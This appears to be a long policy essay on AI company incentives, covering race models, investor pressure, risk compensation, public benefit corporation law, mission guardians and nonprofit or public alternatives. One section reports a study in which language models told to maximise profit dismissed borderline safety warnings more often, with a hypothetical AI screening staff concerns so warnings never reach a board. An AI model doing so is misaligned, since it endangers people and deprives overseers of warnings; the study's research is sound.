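The companies' leaders describe their position in similar terms. In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours. The 1,171 employees wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and some companies' safety policies make their safeguards depend on what rivals do. This doesn't prove that the pressure is as strong as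 they say, since it is also a convenient excuse. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would take their statements as a bid for rules that favour them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a rough model of three companies developing AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In a scenario borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this takes 18 months at full speed and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Under a common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

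The companies go so much faster on their own because each one demands a lot in return for waiting. Add up the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole period. A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces the total by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of companies (3), *r* is the cost of receiving money a month later (0.25%), κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the contest (0.075), and π is the winner's prize as a share of what the whole industry stands to gain (0.5). The first term comes to 0.75%, three times *r*, because each company bears only a third of the danger it adds. The contest adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

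In the model, if one of the three companies slows almost to a stop, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop of 18 percentage points is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but it is still large, and a company that believed the model could hardly say that its own restraint would make no difference.

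Gan's figures are illustrative. The 75% chance of catastrophe is one group's judgement, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though not for the same scenario. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make the companies put half of their computing power into capability research, so the model isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest matters less and the externality explains more than half of the gap on average.

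Competition law may hinder a joint slowdown, because an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to what the law forbids. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even unfounded fear of a lawsuit may discourage companies from working together on safety. The companies already share some information and fund some research through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but that falls well short of agreeing to slow down.

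### Money that can go elsewhere

Some critics think the companies' need for capital matters more than rivalry, and that only companies that maximise profit can stay among the leaders. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips and electricity. The investors and cloud companies that provide them want a return and can support a rival instead, so they have reason to avoid a company that might shelve an expensive model because it could hurt the public. That company then gets fewer chips, trains a weaker model, loses customers and researchers, and finds it harder to raise money again. In the end it must behave like the others or drop out, however well-meaning its executives are.

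Supporters of this argument often point to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, offered jobs to him and his staff, and within days the board had to take him back. Altman seems to accept part of the argument. In September 2026 he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If he meant it, he expects stock-market investors to make such work harder. But OpenAI is losing a lot of money, which may give it other reasons to wait.

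The claim that only profit-maximisers survive is too strong. Investors don't know which strategy will earn the most, and some may back a cautious company because they expect businesses to prefer its products. Anthropic has raised enough money to stay among the leading AI companies even though its investors can't elect most of its board. Critics answer that investors tolerate such arrangements only while they cost little. Only a decision to forgo a lot of money could show whether they are right.

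Profit can also reduce investors' influence over a company. A company that covers its own costs doesn't have to persuade anyone to fund its next model. Google, for example, can pay for AI out of its advertising revenue. By this argument, the risk to the public is greatest while a company spends far more than it earns, as OpenAI does now.

Employees feel some of the same pressure because AI companies pay them partly in shares. If an engineer owns $5 million of stock and a delay lowers the company's value by a tenth, the delay costs that engineer $500,000. A company whose shares stagnate may lose researchers to richer rivals. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one of Apple's AI researchers with a pay package worth more than $200 million.

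Many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* presumably own shares in their companies, so owning shares hasn't kept everyone from speaking up. But they asked the American government to support tools for slowing all the leading developers, and that kind of slowdown would cost them much less than one at their own company alone.

### Using safety gains to go faster

Defenders of the companies point out that profit pays for safety research. Studying the most capable models requires access to them and many chips, and a company that falls behind has neither. This is a good argument for having some careful companies at the front, but the same revenue also pays for making models more capable, and both kinds of research use the same chips. If a company's income doubles and it divides the money as before, it will do twice as much of each.

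Successful safety research might not make the public much safer, because a company may use it to move faster. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, although many later studies found little or no such effect. Training chatbots on human ratings made them more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more powerful ones.

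A simple hypothetical model shows how complete the effect can be. Let *C* be how powerful a company makes its next AI and *S* how much it knows about safety. Suppose its profit is proportional to *C*, and the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−*C*/*S*). The company then maximizes its expected profit by setting *C* equal to *S*.

- When *S* is 1, it chooses *C* = 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 37%.
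- If *S* doubles and the AI stays the same, the chance rises to 61%.
- But the company now prefers *C* = 2, which brings the chance back to 37%.

The company has used all the gains from the safety research to make its product more powerful. This result depends on profit continuing to rise with power. If customers wouldn't pay for power beyond *C* = 1, the company would stop there and the public would keep the whole improvement in safety.

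The result of Gan's model falls between these extremes. In the model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive and companies don't change their speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. Because companies respond by speeding up, the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race, since it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

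Risk compensation isn't always bad for the public. Safer aircraft led far more people to fly, so there are more crashes than there would be if planes were too dangerous to use, but few people would want to go back. Passengers, however, choose to fly and get the benefit. When a company uses better safety methods to release a more powerful AI sooner, much of the remaining danger falls on people who had no say in the decision.

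Risk compensation also occurs only if companies are holding back for fear of an accident. If they are already going as fast as their chips allow, they have no restraint to relax, and safety research makes AI safer. So people who think the companies are completely reckless should worry about risk compensation the least.

### When profit changes how people read a warning

The judgment-proof company knows about the danger and decides that a precaution isn't worth the money. But in practice, a company often has to decide whether there is a danger. An executive who badly wants to release a model may sincerely come to believe that a worrying test result was a mistake, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

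*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether language models do something similar when told to pursue profit. Each of eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional cleaning-products company and reviewed one document containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator noted that four was still below the threshold for telling the board. The other documents had similar reassurances from an in-house expert.

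In a third of the trials, the model had no particular objective. In another third, it was told that its main objective was to maximise profitability, and was warned against both raising false alarms and missing real risks. In the rest, it was also given the profit objective and told the costs of both mistakes. With three documents, three sets of instructions, eight models and 50 repetitions of each combination, there were 3,600 trials. Three language models graded the answers, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the eight models tested.

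The first profit instruction made models dismiss the warning 6.8 percentage points more often. The share of answers that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Spelling out the consequences of both mistakes reduced the effect only a little. Dismissals still rose by 5.4 points, and 66.0% of answers recommended telling the board.

The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without the profit instruction, but the instruction changed how they used financial arguments. With no objective, 56.0% of the reasoning used money as a reason to raise the alarm, for example because an investigation costs less than a lawsuit. Under the first profit instruction, this fell to 46.1%, while the share that used money to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. The models also rated the same facts as less serious.

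In a second experiment, with four models, So removed the warning about false alarms and changed only the objective. Telling the models to maximise profit raised dismissals by 8.3 points, and telling them to maximise growth raised them by 9.7. An objective that mentioned only safety had almost no effect. Because obedient models should have become more cautious when told to pursue safety, So takes this as evidence that the models weren't simply obeying. But the models may already have treated safety as the goal when given no objective, in which case the instruction would have added nothing.

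The results varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly changed. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer cut its shift from about 20 points to 3. The study covered only eight models, so the average depends on which ones So chose, and under the strictest of five statistical methods the average shift just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.060). All eight models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Because every model raised the alarm about obvious dangers whatever its instructions, So also chose documents that were borderline.

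The experiment is weak evidence about executives because they also have colleagues, careers and consciences to think about. It applies more directly to companies that let AI read their internal reports. If an AI company used a model to sort its employees' safety concerns and told it to look after the company's growth, some borderline warnings might never reach the board.

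## The case that a company can be built to put its mission first

If the pursuit of profit changes how people interpret a warning, it may help to give the final decision to people who don't profit. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried this. They raised the money they needed from investors, but gave people the investors hadn't chosen the power to forgo profits. Legal scholars call such people mission guardians.

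### Why a careful company would join the race

The case for founding such a company begins with the belief that someone will build very powerful AI whatever any single company does, and that if careful researchers stay out, the work will be left to people who worry less about the risks. OpenAI's 2018 charter adds that campaigning for safety isn't enough and that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society. Anthropic gives much the same reason for building a technology it warns about.

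A leading AI company has some kinds of influence that a think tank lacks. Its safety researchers can study the most capable models before outsiders see them. Rivals may copy its testing methods, especially if customers and job applicants start asking why they haven't. If the company already meets a strict standard, it can show officials that the standard is practical.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that restraint inside the companies is also desirable because ordinary regulation may struggle with AI. Regulators usually know less than the firms they oversee and may come to share those firms' views, and research can move abroad. Governments might even become the most dangerous actors if they entered an AI arms race.

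But a careful company also adds competition, which could make its rivals hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if one of the existing companies is the first to build very powerful AI, it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful newcomer has a 1 in 4 chance of being first, and if it is, it has only a 10% chance of causing one. If its rivals carry on as before, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. But if the extra competition makes them hurry and their risk goes up to 24%, the overall risk rises to 20.5%. In this example, the newcomer makes things worse if it raises its rivals' risk by more than about 3.3 percentage points.

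In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, adding teams nearly always makes the race more dangerous, which counts against the newcomer. But teams in the model cannot learn safety methods from each other, so it leaves out much of what the founders hoped to achieve.

The plan also fails if the company stops being careful once it has investors to satisfy. The plan's supporters need a reason to expect the company to give up money when it matters, and they look for one in the company's legal structure.

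### What a public benefit corporation has to do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires PBC directors to balance profit against a public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

The statute doesn't explain how to strike the balance, and Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find no Delaware case that does. They point out that a board could give profit a weight of a third or a fifth. It could presumably also give profit nearly all the weight.

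A director's decision about the balance satisfies the duty if the director is informed, has no personal conflict of interest, and doesn't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so a director with $50 million in shares can vote to skip a safety test and still have this protection. Failing to strike the balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless there is a conflict or the charter says otherwise. A charter can therefore excuse directors from paying damages for it.

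The board could lawfully wait for the three weeks of safety tests or release the model immediately. If it waits, it can openly say that stockholders will permanently lose money because of the delay, an admission that would be risky for the directors of an ordinary company. If it releases the model immediately, it can say that it weighed the danger and judged the benefits greater. The law protects directors who want to put safety first but does little to make other directors do so.

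Even that protection may add little, since courts already defer to the directors of ordinary corporations. Weiss adds in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that investors in Silicon Valley startups rarely sue, because a reputation for suing founders is bad for business.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and served the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of success. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company doesn't have to publish the report or have it checked by outsiders unless its charter or bylaws require that.

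Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, when it was still private, so a lawsuit would have required a stake worth $7.6 billion. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, so a $2 million stake is now enough, and a small fund that cared about safety could afford to sue. The fund would still have to show that no sensible person could have approved the board's decision. Patients whose hospital went offline because of an AI model couldn't sue under this law, because the statute exempts directors from any duty to them on account of the public benefit.

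Giving up public benefit corporation status used to be harder. The 2017 version of the law, listed in Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), had a section that set special voting requirements for certain charter changes and mergers. It also gave some stockholders appraisal rights, which let them make the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. The current law has no such section, so a company can drop the status the way it adopted it, by amending its charter. This normally takes a board proposal and a majority of the stockholders' votes. Investors who want a faster release can often help vote to remove the status, unless someone else has a veto. At OpenAI, the Foundation can block any change to the company's stated public benefit.

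Elon Musk's xAI shows how little may happen when a company gives up benefit corporation status. It had become a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the rules are stricter on paper. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada requires such a company to be assessed by an outsider every year and to publish a report on its effects on the public. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC investigation, xAI never delivered such reports. State records show that it ended its benefit status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI.

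For about a year, few people seem to have noticed that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation. In May 2025 one of Musk's lawyers still described it as one, and so did Fortune (2025). A month after the change, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis without the pollution controls it had promised, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, later sued it under the Clean Air Act. Benefit status probably wouldn't have stopped the turbines. Under Delaware's version of the benefit corporation law, at least, the neighbours would have had no right to enforce it.

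### Changing who decides

McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a benefit corporation's duties and reports do little to restrain a company that uses its public purpose as a pretext. They are more hopeful about arrangements that take power away from investors. Under these arrangements, a company can still sell shares, but someone other than the investors chooses its directors.

One way to make a company put its mission first is to give a nonprofit control of it. The nonprofit holds enough votes to appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit's own directors choose their successors, and a state attorney general can step in if they abandon its purpose. The nonprofit can also have the company write stricter duties into its charter. OpenAI's charter, for example, bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when they decide matters of safety and security. Delaware's attorney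 general said the state had negotiated for this "primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025).

Anthropic instead uses a purpose trust, in which trustees look after property for a stated goal rather than for particular people, such as someone's children. The company gives the trust a special class of shares that lets it elect directors but pays no dividends, so the trustees gain nothing when profits rise. Unlike a charity, the trust has no attorney general overseeing it, so much depends on its terms and on who may enforce them.

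A company can also cap its investors' returns and give everything above the cap to a nonprofit. Suppose the cap is $10 billion, and investors must choose between a cautious plan that is certain to earn them $10 billion and a reckless one with an even chance of earning $100 billion or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan would be worth $50 billion to them on average, and they would probably prefer it. With the cap, it is worth only $5 billion, so they prefer the cautious plan.

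The cap doesn't affect the choice when the possible winnings fall below it. If the cautious plan would earn $2 billion and the reckless one had an even chance of earning $6 billion, the reckless plan would be worth more on average with or without a cap. A cap also gives the nonprofit a reason to favor recklessness, since it would collect $90 billion if the first reckless plan succeeded. For the cap to work, the nonprofit's directors must care more about the mission than about having a great deal of money to give away.

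Weiss doubts that caps on returns restrain the investors who matter most. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to the technology or to win a customer for their other products. A cap on a cloud company's shares doesn't limit what it earns by selling the startup computing power. Investors close to their cap may also oppose spending on safety that would make the company more valuable later, because they would gain little from it. OpenAI introduced a cap in 2019 and dropped it in 2025, apparently in part because SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made new funding depend on its removal.

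Supporters of guardians can point to a longer record in Europe, especially Denmark, where foundations own and control many ordinary businesses. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that most studies find these firms perform about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability, even though the foundations' boards choose their own successors and answer to no stockholders. The smaller body of research on how these firms treat the public suggests that they do at least as well as others.

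### Guardians who do too little

Critics usually argue that guardians will give way. Guardians may have the legal right to stop a release, but the company cannot exist without other people's money, chips and work. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2023 that even creative governance would struggle to tame the profit motive because AI companies need so much cash.

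Weiss makes the argument more precise by separating formal from informal control. Votes and vetoes give formal control, but anyone who supplies something the company can't do without, such as a founder's knowledge, has informal control even without a board seat. Guardians who care only about the public may still give in to that person, because refusing might cause the company to fail and leave the field to rivals they trust less.

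*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, also blames employees for the pressure to maximise profit. Their shares give them a large personal interest in future profits, making them what the chapter calls "superstakeholders." Keeping investors away from the board doesn't remove this pressure, since the company can't build anything without its researchers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The chapter predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards maximising profit despite their structures.

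The prediction that a company will drift from its mission is hard to test, because a company that releases a model quickly may have given in to employees who want their shares to rise, or its guardians may have judged the model safe. Employees also don't always favor whatever raises the value of their shares. At a company known for caution, some of the best researchers might quit if it became reckless, and their support would give the guardians some informal power. So a company's early hiring may affect its later conduct as much as its charter does.

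Guardians can also fail because they don't know enough. Weiss points out that outside board members know less about the company than its founders do, and good intentions don't help them spot a danger nobody has told them about. The person best able to explain a model's test results to them is often a founder who wants to release it.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, agree that guardians may give in to investors. They add that guardians may act boldly, hurt investors, and end up with the opposite of what they wanted. If guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, the structure has arguably worked as its designers intended. Fried and Reiter count it as a failure only when guardians damage both the investors' interests and the mission, which they call "double trouble."

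Fried and Reiter, whose main example is an ice cream company, argue that directors appointed to guard a company's mission are dangerous because they lack accountability. Investors can link an ordinary director's pay to the share price and vote the director out if results are poor. But nobody can measure how much a guardian has benefited humanity well enough to base pay on it, and no one can replace guardians who choose their own successors.

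In 2000 Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for its progressive politics. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an 11-member board for the company, with two Unilever appointees and nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of the Ben & Jerry's trademark they considered inconsistent with the brand.

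For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. In 2008, according to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open.

The arrangement broke down in public in July 2021. The independent directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, had decided that selling ice cream in the territories Israel has held since 1967 was inconsistent with the company's values. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would let Avi Zinger's licence expire at the end of 2022. Zinger had sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Under Israeli law he couldn't refuse to sell in the territories while selling in Israel, so ending those sales probably meant leaving Israel altogether. But the announcement said that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The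 chief executive had insisted on saying so, and the board told NBC that it disagreed.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued over the directors' attempt to end the sales, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to run the business in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked.

The directors also sued Unilever. The settlement that December included $5 million for human rights groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's consent, and a promise to buy from Palestinian almond growers. The directors sued again in 2024, claiming Unilever had broken the agreement, which Unilever denied. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum set a nine-year term limit that forced out Mittal and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather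 than sign its code of conduct. By early 2026 only the two company appointees remained on the board, and the former directors were asking a court to let them challenge the changes.

The story clearly shows guardians defeating their own aim in Israel. It is weaker evidence of what they cost investors. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a short period and that its chief executive resigned during the dispute. But Unilever had also just released disappointing results, and the headline of an article they cite for the fall in the share price blames rising commodity prices. Another headline they cite links the chief executive's departure to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

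The directors also had mixed success in pursuing their own mission. They apparently saved a factory and won money for causes they supported, though they later had to fight over the payments. Fried and Reiter describe these payments as a cost the directors imposed on Unilever, but from the directors' point of view, winning them was a success.

Fried and Reiter's second example is OpenAI, whose directors seem to have dismissed Altman partly out of concern for safety. He returned within days, and several of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left. To reduce the risk of such episodes, Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of stockholders remove the guardians, as Anthropic's structure does. They accept that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

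### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Guardians control some large and successful companies without any such trouble, which might reassure an investor in OpenAI. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, and its trustees choose their own successors. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, a foundation chooses most of the shareholder-elected directors.

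Fried and Reiter think the comparison is misleading because those guardians want the company to make money, so their interests mostly match the investors'. The Hershey trust exists to support a school that depends on income from the chocolate business. Its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who sacrificed profits for some other goal. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes include giving the company a stable basis and supporting medical research and hospital work on diabetes. The company's dividends fund the research and hospital work.

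The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg distinguish between nonprofits that own a company to earn income for their charitable work and nonprofits that control a company to make the business itself serve a social goal. Hershey is an example of the first arrangement. OpenAI is meant to serve a social goal directly, and its guardians may have to stop it from selling a profitable product.

This weakens the European evidence considerably. Fried and Reiter think their point about Novo Nordisk may apply to most foundation-owned Danish firms. If so, the studies show that a foundation can run a business well when the business funds the foundation's charitable work. They provide much less evidence about what a foundation will do when the business itself is dangerous.

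OpenAI is a mixed case. After the 2025 reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of the company, and the Foundation's directors decide which causes receive the money it makes. Every profitable release gives them more to spend on causes they care about, so they have an incentive to approve it. Anthropic's trustees don't have that incentive because their trust has no claim on the company's profits.

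### How much three firms can show

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors couldn't remove the guardians at the first two, and both companies had a crisis. With only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true crisis rate runs from about 16% to 100%. The record looks milder when measured by time. By 2026 the two companies had spent a combined total of more than 30 years under guardians, or roughly 16 years per crisis. Fried and Reiter say that such arrangements may work well for a long time, and that they don't know whether it is good for society that investors can't remove OpenAI's guardians.

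The count also depends on which companies are included. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have guardians but no outside investors, so Fried and Reiter leave them out. That makes sense for a study of conflict with investors, but a study of whether guardians can keep any company faithful to a purpose would include all three.

A comparison based on public events will also tend to make guardians look worse than they are, because quiet successes are easy to miss. If OpenAI's guardians persuaded its managers to delay a model by a month, outsiders might never hear about it, but the dismissal of Altman was widely reported. The Waterbury factory is public knowledge only because the directors mentioned it in a lawsuit 14 years later.

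In both crises, the guardians used a formal power and then lost to people with more practical power, which fits Weiss's argument better than the idea that guardians had too much power. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott but didn't control the contracts or staff needed to carry it out. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make the employees stay. Giving investors a kill switch would make such defeats rarer mainly by discouraging guardians from acting. To win, guardians would need support from key employees and a secure supply of money and chips before they refused anything important.

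Even if guardians succeed in keeping their own company out of a dangerous project, they might protect few people. Fried and Reiter argue that if guardians at one or two AI companies turn down a profitable but dangerous project, companies without guardians will rush to take it on. They also expect few other companies to appoint guardians voluntarily, at least without giving investors a way to remove them.

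## The case for nonprofits, universities and governments instead

If guardians inside a company tend to lose to its investors and employees, one response is to build AI in organisations without investors. Nonprofits, universities and government laboratories have no shareholders to profit when they skip a safety test. But their leaders still have budgets to defend and rivals to beat, so whether they would be more careful than a company depends on what they personally gain and lose.

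### Why nonprofits exist

Sometimes a buyer can't tell what they got for their money. A man who pays for his mother's care home in another city doesn't know how often anyone helps her out of bed. A for-profit home can provide less care than it promised, and its owners can keep the difference. The law professor Henry Hansmann called this problem contract failure and in 1980 proposed it as the reason nonprofits exist. A nonprofit can't pay its surplus to owners, so its managers gain less from cheating and buyers have more reason to trust it. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, calls contract failure the leading economic theory of nonprofits.

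The rule weakens the temptation without removing it. Suppose a home could save $10,000 per resident on nursing without any family noticing. Owners could keep the money. Nonprofit managers would have to spend it inside the organisation, but could spend it on better offices or their own salaries. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, goes further and concludes that nonprofits aren't generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing what the two kinds of manager would gain from cheating is the wrong method, because a manager who gains little may still cheat if they would lose even less by getting caught.

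AI fits the first half of Hansmann's theory well, since customers can't fully judge a model's safety. But the theory is about sellers who cheat their customers, and many of the people AI could hurt aren't customers. A nonprofit could be completely honest with its users and still release a model that helps someone attack a hospital. Its researchers might want to be first for fame, or because they think a rival would do more harm. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams skimp on safety because they mind losing, whether or not money is the reason.

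### When a contract can't describe what the public wants

A government that wants something done can hire people to do it or pay a company. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when each is better. If a contract could describe everything the government wanted, the choice wouldn't matter, because employees and contractors could get the same instructions. Their model deals with cases where a contract can't describe everything.

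In the model, a prison manager can work on two kinds of idea, neither of which breaks the contract. One kind, such as hiring cheaper guards, saves an amount *c* but does harm worth *b* to the prison's quality. The other kind improves quality by an amount β, after its costs.

A private contractor controls the prison, so he can cut costs without asking and keep everything he saves. To get paid for better quality he has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split the value equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of idea, and the government could replace him and still use part of what he thought of. If λ is the share of an idea's value that depends on that particular manager, the ideas are worth the following amounts, before subtracting the manager's effort:

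- To society: *c* − *b* + β
- To a contractor: *c* + β/2
- To a public manager: λ(*c* − *b* + β)/2

The contractor doesn't count the harm, *b*, when he decides whether to cut costs. Suppose that hiring cheaper guards would save $1 million, do $900,000 of harm and take effort worth $300,000. Society would lose $200,000, but the contractor would gain $700,000, so he would hire them. A public manager wouldn't make the same effort, because he would get at most $50,000 for it.

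Another idea might improve quality by $1 million and take effort worth $400,000. The contractor would get $500,000 and go ahead, which is good for everyone. A public manager with a λ of one half would get only $250,000 and so would not pursue it. The case for public provision is therefore strongest when hidden cost-cutting does a lot of harm and new ideas matter little.

Hart and colleagues think prisons fit that description. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for them, but they barely covered when guards may use force or how good the guards must be. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, mostly because they spent less on staff. In one comparison in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries over 15 months, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state thought different reporting practices might explain some of this gap. At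 an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified what kind of workers the company should hire, but the company could still hire people who had guarded warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

These are small samples, and the New Jersey case also counts against the government. The company had plainly broken its promises on training, and the immigration service didn't do what it could to enforce them.

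The model applies to AI because, as Hart and colleagues point out, regulation works much like an incomplete contract. New ideas matter a great deal in AI, which favours private companies. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers for that reason, and because a government can specify how a weapon must perform. If regulators could write a test that every safe AI system passes and every dangerous one fails, AI would resemble weapons. Without such a test, AI is more like prisons, because a company can save money in ways the rules don't mention. Hart and colleagues also assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the money saved. Skipping a test on a dangerous AI system could do far more harm than that, which would strengthen the case for public control.

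Very powerful AI might resemble an army more than a weapon. Hart and colleagues explain why nobody seriously proposes to privatise the armed forces. A company that owned a country's nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless it got a huge payment. A general could try the same thing, but a government can dismiss a general on suspicion alone. It has to wait for a contractor to break the contract, and by then it might be too late.

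The argument so far assumes that the government wants what the public wants. When Hart and colleagues drop that assumption, they conclude that politicians who can sell contracts for bribes will privatise too much, while those who reward supporters with public jobs will privatise too little.

### Evidence from hospitals and care homes

Health care offers a good test of these theories, because companies, nonprofits and governments provide the same service to people who can't easily judge its quality. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten American states, using records of more than 1.17 million admissions of Medicare patients, most of them elderly. For-profit hospitals had about 5 more deaths within 30 days per 1,000 surgical patients, and about 11 more per 1,000 medical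 patients, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and for features of the hospitals.

Nurse staffing seemed to explain 40% to 45% of the difference. In the for-profit hospitals, 71% of nurses said staffing wasn't safe, compared with 54% in the nonprofits. The for-profit hospitals weren't short of money: their average operating margin was 6.9%, while the nonprofits' was -1.8%.

The study compares different hospitals at one point in time, so the for-profit hospitals may differ from the others in ways the records don't show. Results also vary by illness. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals were slightly less likely to die during their first stay (6.26% against 6.53%) but more likely to need readmission.

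Studying the same institutions before and after they change owners gives better evidence. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) did this for American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which buy businesses with investors' and lenders' money and typically aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. These firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017.

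After private equity firms bought nursing homes, the homes took in healthier patients, which partly hid the effect on care. A simple comparison shows deaths rising by only about 2%. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a home close to where they live. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill a patient is, so distance sorts patients between homes partly by chance. By this method, going to a private equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by 11%. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the care, spent 3% fewer hours per patient.

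The comparison homes were also run for profit, so the study measures what happens when owners push harder for profit. The effects of private equity vary. Miller, in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, describes a study of 49 hospitals in which emergency department deaths rose by 13% relative to similar hospitals, after the new owners cut salary spending in those departments by 18%. But *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* reports fewer deaths among heart attack patients after such purchases. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions when the firms bought primary care practices.

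The evidence on governments is less clear. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines 258 American public hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. It estimates that by the end of that period privatization was causing about 920 extra deaths a year and saving local governments $694 million a year. The savings were roughly $750,000 per extra death, whereas American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million.

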